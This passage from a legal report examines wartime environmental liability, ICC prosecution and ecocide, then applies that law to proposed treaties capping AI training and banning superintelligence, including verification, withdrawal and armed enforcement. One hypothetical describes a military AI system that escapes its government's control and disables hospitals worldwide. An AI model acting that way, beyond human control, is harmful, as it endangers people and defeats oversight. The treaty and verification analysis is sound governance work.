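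The American Society of International Law reports that the commission will cover damage in Ukraine's territory, including its territorial sea, exclusive economic zone and continental shelf. Damage from an oil spill off Odesa would therefore qualify, but Romania could not claim for oil that drifted onto its own beaches. The UNCC, by contrast, made environmental awards to neighbouring states such as Iran and Jordan.

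If the commission follows the UNCC in treating the unlawful invasion as the basis of liability, Ukraine's claim for the Kakhovka dam would be much simpler. Ukraine would have to prove that the flood was a direct result of the invasion and show what it cost, but not that the damage was "long-term", or perhaps even that Russian troops set the explosives.

The main obstacle to reparation is funding. Iraq accepted liability and paid from its oil income, but Russia has not accepted liability, and the convention anticipates a compensation fund but does not create one. Frozen Russian state assets are the obvious source of money, but lawyers disagree about whether governments can take them without breaching Russia's sovereign immunity.

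### The war crime of environmental damage

States pay compensation, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals. Its treaty, the Rome Statute, mentions the natural environment only once, in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), which covers wars between states. A prosecutor must prove four things:

- The accused launched an attack.
- The attack would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.
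- That damage would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated.
- The accused acted intentionally and knew that the attack would cause such damage.

A conviction does not require the damage to occur, but the knowledge requirement is strict. Suppose an officer bombs a refinery, honestly believing that the fire will burn out within a week, and it poisons the groundwater for thirty years. The officer is not guilty, even if a more careful officer would have foreseen the damage. The officer's state might still have breached Additional Protocol I, which covers damage that an attacker should expect.

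An older case shows that a commander's honest but mistaken belief can excuse extensive destruction. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had the Norwegian province of Finnmark burned as his army retreated, because he thought Soviet forces were close behind. They were not, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, holding that it had to judge the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

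The "clearly excessive" test adds a second defence, which the Protocol does not allow. An officer who foresaw decades of damage can argue that the military advantage justified it. This defence would not have helped the Iraqi commanders much in 1991, since burning an oil field during a retreat brings little military advantage.

According to the Environmental Law Institute, nobody has faced charges at the ICC for environmental damage under this provision, probably because the bar is high. The ICC has used the rest of the article in its 2024 arrest warrants for four senior Russians, which allege that strikes on Ukraine's power grid caused excessive harm to civilians and civilian objects. This suggests that the threshold for environmental harm is a bigger obstacle than the test of military advantage.

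### The ICC prosecutor's policy

On 4 December 2025 the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (ICC) published a policy on environmental damage after two rounds of public consultation. A prosecutor's policy cannot create crimes, so the office will look for environmental harm within the ICC's four existing crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. *From Policy to Practice* (Sarliève and Martini, 2026) overstates the change when it says that severe environmental harm "can now be prosecuted as an international crime".

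This approach could still be more useful than Article 8(2)(b)(iv). If a militia poisons wells to drive people from their land, prosecutors can charge forcible displacement if the crime's other elements are present. They don't have to meet the environmental threshold, and they can bring the charge in a civil war too. The ICC's 2010 warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, treated the contamination of wells in Darfur as part of alleged genocide. The approach doesn't help when the damage harms few people, as with the poisoned tundra described earlier.

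The policy may not lead to prosecutions. The office promised in 2016 to give particular consideration to crimes involving environmental destruction, and no environmental prosecution followed. Truth Hounds (2025), a Ukrainian human rights group, urged the office to use the latest environmental research methods and to prosecute individual corporate officers. Both would need specialists and money, which a policy alone cannot provide.

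### The proposal for a crime of ecocide

In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute as a fifth crime, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo later supported them. Their definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" that the accused knows are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment.

| | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | Proposed crime of ecocide |
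|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The state | The individual | The individual |
| Harm | Widespread, long-term and severe | Widespread, long-term and severe | Severe, and either widespread or long-term |
| State of mind | The attacker intended or should have expected the damage | The accused knew the attack would cause it | The accused knew it was substantially likely |
| Justification | None | Military advantage, unless the damage is clearly excessive | None if the act is unlawful; otherwise social and economic benefits, unless the damage is clearly excessive |
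| When it applies | Wars between states | Wars between states | War and peace |

In war, the change from "and" to "or" would let prosecutors charge someone over the Kuwaiti fires or the Kakhovka flood without first settling whether "long-term" means years or decades. But it is unclear how to weigh "social and economic benefits" in a battle, so in wartime the crime would probably depend on whether the act was unlawful under the law of armed conflict. *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026), an ICC Forum debate, examines whether the definition is too broad or vague, and whether it suits a court that has focused on harm to people.

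Adoption is some way off. According to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, an amendment needs a two-thirds majority of the ICC's member states and then ratification. A government that fears prosecution could decline to ratify. National law has moved faster. The Environmental Law Institute counts fourteen states, along with the European Union, that have adopted a crime of ecocide. Ukraine has had one for more than twenty years, and its prosecutors are using it to investigate the destruction of the dam.

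### Whether liability restrains a state at war

Iraq was warned before its forces blew up Kuwait's oil fields in February 1991. In October 1990 the Security Council reminded it in resolution 674 that it was liable for losses from the invasion. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate the destruction of the oil fields. Few governments will receive a clearer threat, though one case cannot prove that liability never deters.

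Part of the reason is that the people who decide to cause the damage rarely pay for it. The UNCC had made about $17 billion available when Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003, so later governments, and the Iraqis who depended on them, bore about two thirds of the total. Because the fund took a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, more destruction would have made the debt last longer without raising the annual payments much.

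Basing liability on the illegality of the war also gives the defending side no reason to fight more carefully, since the aggressor pays for the damage that both sides cause. Claims based on the law of armed conflict are harder to prove, but they can be brought against either side.

The prospect of paying compensation seems more likely to influence an occupier that expects to remain solvent and subject to a court. Such a government has time to take legal advice, and the Congo judgment gives it a reason to police looting by its allies. The incentive is still weak, however. Uganda was ordered to pay for looted natural resources about two decades after the looting, and the amount was close to an expert's estimate of their value, so the award required little more than returning that value.

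Criminal law applies to the people who give the orders, but officers have little reason to fear an environmental charge because no international prosecutor has ever brought one. A few convictions, even in national courts, would probably do more to change this than another policy would.

Compensation has done more to repair damage than to prevent it. It also gives governments a good reason to survey their soil, rivers and forests in peacetime. A lack of pre-war data made the claims against Iraq harder to assess, and the Congo recovered nothing for its lost forest because it could not show the Court how to measure the damage.

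## What this law would mean for a treaty limiting dangerous AI

Researchers have proposed treaties to stop anyone from building AI systems that people could not control, but states have not concluded one. Like an environmental agreement, such a treaty would be written mainly for peacetime, to prevent harm that crosses borders, and some of its parties might later go to war with each other. The law on environmental treaties in wartime is therefore one guide to whether an AI treaty would last through a war.

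No treaty limiting dangerous AI is in force, so no court has applied the 2011 articles to one. The legal conclusions below are this report's own application of those articles and related law, not an accepted reading, except where they are credited to a named author.

### What the proposals provide for war

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's governance team published a revised version in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it article by article.

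Both versions ban artificial superintelligence, which the website version defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To stay well short of it, they also ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than ten times as many. Governments would also have to move large clusters of AI chips, roughly those worth more than $500,000, into declared sites that inspectors could monitor.

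A shorter treaty with the same training limit comes from Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

| | MIRI, website version | MIRI, November 2025 version | Miotti and Wasil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A new agency with a conference of all parties and a 15-member council | A technical body under a council that starts with only the United States and China | The parties promise to negotiate an agency |
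| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, for "extraordinary events" | 12 months' notice | Six months' notice, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" |
| Armed force against a violator | Allowed as a last resort | Allowed as a last resort | No provision |
| War between parties for other reasons | No clause | No clause | No clause |

None of the three texts has a clause on whether it would stay in force if its parties went to war over something other than AI. Miotti and Wasil's ban covers "civilian or military" development, so a government could not exempt its armed forces, but that wording does not establish whether the ban would continue during a war between parties. MIRI's two versions provide for armed action between parties, but only to stop dangerous AI work. The website version was written by people who admit that they are not well versed in international law and who expect experts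 to review any real treaty.

### Armed force as a means of enforcement

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions.

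A missile strike on another state's data centre would start an armed conflict under the 2011 articles, which cover any resort to armed force between states. MIRI's draft assumes that the treaty would stay in force during such a conflict. After a strike, the treaty's agency can certify that the banned work has ended, and the council has to review whether the strike was necessary and proportionate. Neither step would make much sense if the strike had suspended the treaty between the two states.

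The legal basis for such strikes is weak, however. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is not an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over conflicting treaties, so the parties could not make a strike lawful just by agreeing that it was not aggression.

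An unlawful strike meant to enforce the treaty could weaken it. The state that was hit could claim self-defence and try to suspend any AI limits that hindered its defence. The attacking state, as the aggressor, could not suspend the treaty for its own benefit.

A separate problem is that the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects. If a private company is training a banned system for commercial use in a data centre on the edge of a city, and the centre does not contribute to military action, no army may attack it, however dangerous the system is. The draft requires parties only to minimise collateral harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is weaker than the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Those rules would still apply.

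### MIRI's draft and the survival test

Suppose instead that the United States and China have both joined the website version, and that a naval clash between them leads to a war unrelated to AI. Brazil, another party, stays neutral.

War would not end the treaty automatically, and no clause in the treaty covers war, so lawyers would turn to its wording and purpose. Both favour keeping it in force, because the treaty has unlimited duration and its parties recognise that superintelligence anywhere would threaten them all. War would also give governments a stronger motive to build more powerful systems, so a treaty that lapsed when war began would remove the limits when the parties most needed them.

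The exit clause also suggests that the treaty would stay in force during a war. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and spend that time handing over or disabling its large chip clusters under supervision. The parties would have had little reason to agree to such a slow exit if a war could release them immediately.

Lawyers could also ask whether the draft belongs to a category of treaty that the 2011 articles presume to continue. Two categories are plausible:

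- **Multilateral law-making treaties.** The website version sets general rules for all its parties, so it could claim this category. The November version would start as an agreement between two countries, and could claim it only after others had joined.
- **Constituent instruments of international organisations.** The website version would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, a council and a secretariat, much like existing organisations. The technical body in the November version also has staff and a director-general, but it depends more on the two governments' own inspectors and intelligence agencies, so the claim is less clear.

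Miotti and Wasil's treaty could fit only the first category, because it commits the parties just to negotiate the creation of an agency. None of the drafts could easily fit the environmental category, because their purpose is not to protect the environment, even though a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might also ruin much of nature.

Even a strong claim to the second category might not preserve the whole treaty, because the presumption may apply to only part of it. The agency might survive the war with its offices and budget while the training limit lapsed. The better view is that the two are inseparable, because the agency exists to enforce the limit, but the United States or China could argue otherwise.

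If China and the United States went to war, the treaty would be most secure in relation to a party outside the war, such as Brazil. Even if the two enemies suspended the treaty between themselves, each would still owe Brazil the duty not to train a forbidden system, and training one for use against the other would breach that duty. The November version would lack this protection at first, since its two founding members might be the two states at war.

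The exit clause, however, covers withdrawal but not suspension. A state at war could announce that it was suspending the treaty, and might argue that it did not have to wait 12 months or give up its chips. It could then finish training the system while the other parties were still disputing the suspension.

Self-defence creates another difficulty, as it did for the marsh, because both governments would claim to be the victim and so entitled to suspend any limits that hindered their defence. Either can veto a Security Council decision on which of them was the victim.

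### Whether the AI limits amount to "total restraint"

In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to read environmental treaties as imposing duties of "total restraint", because it did not believe states had meant to give up their right of self-defence. Whether the same reasoning would weaken an AI treaty depends on which of the treaty's duties is at issue.

The ban on superintelligence is a duty of total restraint. It has no exception for military need, so a government could not build such a system even to avoid losing a war. But the Court's objection is weak here because, under the draft's definition, the banned system could destroy humanity, including the state that built it. A state that gives it up therefore does not lose a useful means of defence.

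The training limit is more vulnerable because it covers systems that are much less dangerous. A government under attack could plausibly argue that a new model slightly above the limit would help it find enemy submarines or defend its power grid. A court that followed the 1996 opinion might doubt that the parties had given up such systems without saying so.

The duties to register chips and report training runs do not restrain the use of force, so the Court's reasoning gives no ground for ending them. They could still be hard to carry out in war, because the register would list the location, type and number of chips in each large cluster, and this information would help an enemy choose targets.

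States can agree to bans that apply in all circumstances if they write this into the treaty, as they did in the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The AI treaty drafts contain no comparable wording.

### Three designs and what each would miss

The treaties discussed earlier offer three models for an AI agreement.

| Design | Example | What it controls | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
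| Ban on hostile use | ENMOD | Deliberate use of a technique to harm another party | Development, accidents and harm to non-parties |
| Ban on damage above a threshold | Additional Protocol I | Methods of warfare that a state intends or expects to cause extreme damage | Peacetime development, and harm that the developer did not expect |
| Continuous duties | Environmental agreements | Conduct in peacetime, including within a state's own territory | Development that a government can justify under flexible duties |

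A government might train a powerful AI system to plan its military campaigns, then lose control of it, and the system might disable hospitals around the world. A treaty modelled on ENMOD would not cover this, because nobody would have used the system to attack those hospitals. Building and storing the system would also have been legal under the treaty.

A threshold modelled on Additional Protocol I would be hard to apply to AI because it would depend on what the government had expected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists disagreement about the risks as one way AI differs from nuclear technology. A government could therefore cite respected experts who had thought the system was safe. The threshold would also apply only once someone planned to use a harmful method of warfare, and by then the dangerous system may already exist.

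The Protocol requires states to review weapons during development. But each state conducts its own review, and a general-purpose system built by a private company may not count as a weapon.

Continuous duties suit the problem better because they apply before any harm occurs and do not depend on hostile intent. The government in the example would have had to report the training run and perhaps let inspectors see it. But many environmental duties are loosely worded, so an AI treaty would need fixed limits like those proposed by MIRI and by Miotti and Wasil.

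The AI drafts also differ from all three designs because they don't fit the assumption behind suspension, that the parties can later return to where they were. A wetland can recover at least partly after a war, and a government can resume its reports. But a state that trained a forbidden system during a suspension could not restore the earlier position, since copies might survive even if it deleted the original.

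The Vienna Convention bars parties from obstructing the resumption of a suspended treaty. If a treaty against building a superintelligence were suspended, the other parties could argue that this rule still prohibits building one, because doing so would make it pointless to resume the treaty. No court has applied the rule in this way, and drafters should not rely on it.

### A wartime clause

The simplest improvement would be to add a clause saying that the treaty applies in all circumstances, including armed conflict between its parties, and that no party may suspend the limits on training.

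A strict clause might discourage governments from joining, especially those that expect a war. Drafters could reduce this problem by letting parties postpone routine meetings or visits to sites near the fighting, while the ban on superintelligence continues without exception. They would also have to decide in advance what happens to the training limit if a party comes under attack. Leaving that open would repeat the uncertainty of the 1996 opinion.

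A clause on war would also help if states used AI systems to carry out their treaty duties. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent could keep refusing forbidden instructions after foreign inspectors had left. But if the treaty had no clause on war, the agent would have to decide whether the war had suspended the treaty. A government could also order its engineers to replace the agent, so this method could only supplement inspection.

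### Duties to neutral states

The treaty should specify that each party owes every other party a duty to observe the training limit. A neutral state could then demand compliance without proving that it had suffered damage. This matters more for AI than for most environmental harm. Lebanon could use photographs of the oil on its beaches as evidence of damage, but a neutral state would want to act before an AI system had harmed anyone.

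It would also help if several countries that are unlikely to fight each other joined before the treaty entered into force. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so it too could take effect without a neutral party.

With shared duties, however, one serious violation during a war could entitle every other party to suspend the treaty, because each state would limit its AI systems on the understanding that its rivals did the same, as under a disarmament treaty. A clause could prevent this by allowing sanctions against the violator but not a general suspension.

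### Inspection during fighting

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how verification failed under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to keep to the numerical limits, but their compliance became harder to confirm without inspections. This happened although the United States and Russia were not at war with each other. Russia suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing from it, and MIRI's draft leaves the option of suspension open.

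The two versions of MIRI's draft would respond very differently if inspectors left:

- Under the November version, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10²² operations. If they went home because of a war, no new run of that size could lawfully begin. This is a safe default, but also one that a government at war would be tempted to ignore.
- Under the website version, the agency has 30 days to respond to a proposed run, though it can extend this period. If it does not respond, the run goes ahead. A war that closed the agency's offices could therefore turn its silence into permission.

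The website version has the better council, though. Its 15 members usually decide by majority, and ten are enough for a meeting, so the council could keep working if the United States and China were at war and stayed away. In the November version, those two countries must agree on every decision. If scientists discovered a cheaper way to train dangerous systems, the director-general could tighten the limits at once, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

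A good treaty would combine the strict default with the larger council. It would also provide for inspectors from neutral states, since both versions let the inspected party reject members of a challenge inspection team. Inspectors can sometimes work in a war zone. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, even though Russia occupies the plant. But fighting delayed the repairs at Nowruz and kept the Ramsar Convention's consultants away from the front in Ukraine.

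Another option, discussed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), is for the signatories to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, which they could withhold to stop development. This arrangement would not require inspectors to cross a front line. But an enemy could also withhold a key to shut down useful services, so a state that expected war would have a strong reason to remove the locks before the fighting began.

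Monitored data centres also need protection from attack, and the protected zones in the 2022 principles suggest a way to provide it. The parties to an AI treaty could agree not to attack declared data centres that do no military work. Without such a promise, they might fear that listing their data centres in the register would expose the chips there to attack.

### Limits on withdrawal

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than the notice required by about 70 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. This is meant to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the treaty starts to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long.

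A short notice period is sensible in peacetime, but in war it would defeat much of the treaty's purpose. A government could give notice when fighting began and lawfully start a much larger training run four months later. A twelve-month period would be safer, though many wars last longer than that.

The phrase "extraordinary events" does little to restrict withdrawal. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, so a war over a border might not qualify. But the withdrawing state decides what is related, and could claim that the enemy's use of AI had made the war relevant. Similar wording in the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not prevent a lasting dispute over North Korea's withdrawal, which Finke reports the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate.

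Additional Protocol I provides a stronger model. If a state gives notice of withdrawal and is still at war a year later, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The 1997 landmine convention has a similar rule, which Ukraine tried to avoid in 2025 by announcing that it was suspending the convention rather than withdrawing. An AI treaty would therefore have to block both withdrawal and suspension during war.

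### Whether environmental law is the closest analogy

One argument for treating an AI treaty like an environmental one is that the harm could reach everyone. An AI system built by one of the enemies could harm states that took no part in the war, as oil spills in the Iran–Iraq war harmed other Gulf states. On this view, two enemies should not be able to cancel a protection that they also owe to others. Silja Vöneky argues that treaties serving the community of states should stay in force between enemies, and that argument would apply even more strongly to limits on dangerous AI than to protections for most wetlands.

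The obvious objection is that governments disagree about the harm from AI. Many experts doubt that AI threatens human survival, whereas nobody doubts that burning oil wells pollute the air. Supporters can answer that states would join such a treaty only if they had accepted the danger, so a party that later denied it would contradict its own commitment. That answer is convincing for the ban on superintelligence but less so for the lower training limit, which is a precaution and may turn out to be stricter than necessary.

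A more serious objection is that AI helps states fight, so limiting it could set back a state at war far more than preserving a marsh would. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) lists targeting, planning and intelligence analysis among the military uses now under discussion, and cites reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

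A limit on AI training could also preserve one country's lead, an effect on the balance of power that few environmental treaties have. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Hatz describes a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance.

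Supporters can reply that the AI drafts would leave most existing military uses alone. Armies could keep running current models, and MIRI's draft permits research on many specific applications. Supporters can also argue that a system nobody can control would not be much of an advantage. These points are sound, but governments would still have to give up the next generation of systems without knowing whether they would be controllable and useful in war, because they could find out only by building them.

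Critics can also argue that weapons treaties are closer precedents for an AI treaty than environmental ones. Some ban development as well as use, provide for detailed inspections and apply regardless of military need. Nearly all the precedents MIRI lists for its draft are weapons agreements, including treaties on nuclear arsenals and warships.

The usual reply is that AI is not a weapon. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that critics often object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect than nuclear technology and depends more on private companies. In these respects an AI treaty looks more like the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, and the protocol restricts trade in them with non-parties. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly make it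 hard for non-parties to buy AI chips.

Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because the comparison can also show which policies would fail. Comparing AI with the problems environmental law addresses can be useful for the same reason. Finke treats AI as a mixture, with a risk of extinction comparable to that from nuclear and biological weapons, and economic costs of restraint comparable to those of environmental protection.

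Environmental law is therefore, at most, the closest analogy in some respects. Weapons treaties are the better model for what an AI treaty should forbid, how to verify compliance, and how to word a ban that has to continue in war.

Environmental law is more useful for judging the AI drafts as they stand, because most environmental treaties also lack a clause on war. Under the 2011 list, those treaties are presumed to continue during war, but the list has no category for arms control. If an AI treaty still had no clause on war and a court treated it as an arms control agreement, that presumption might not apply.
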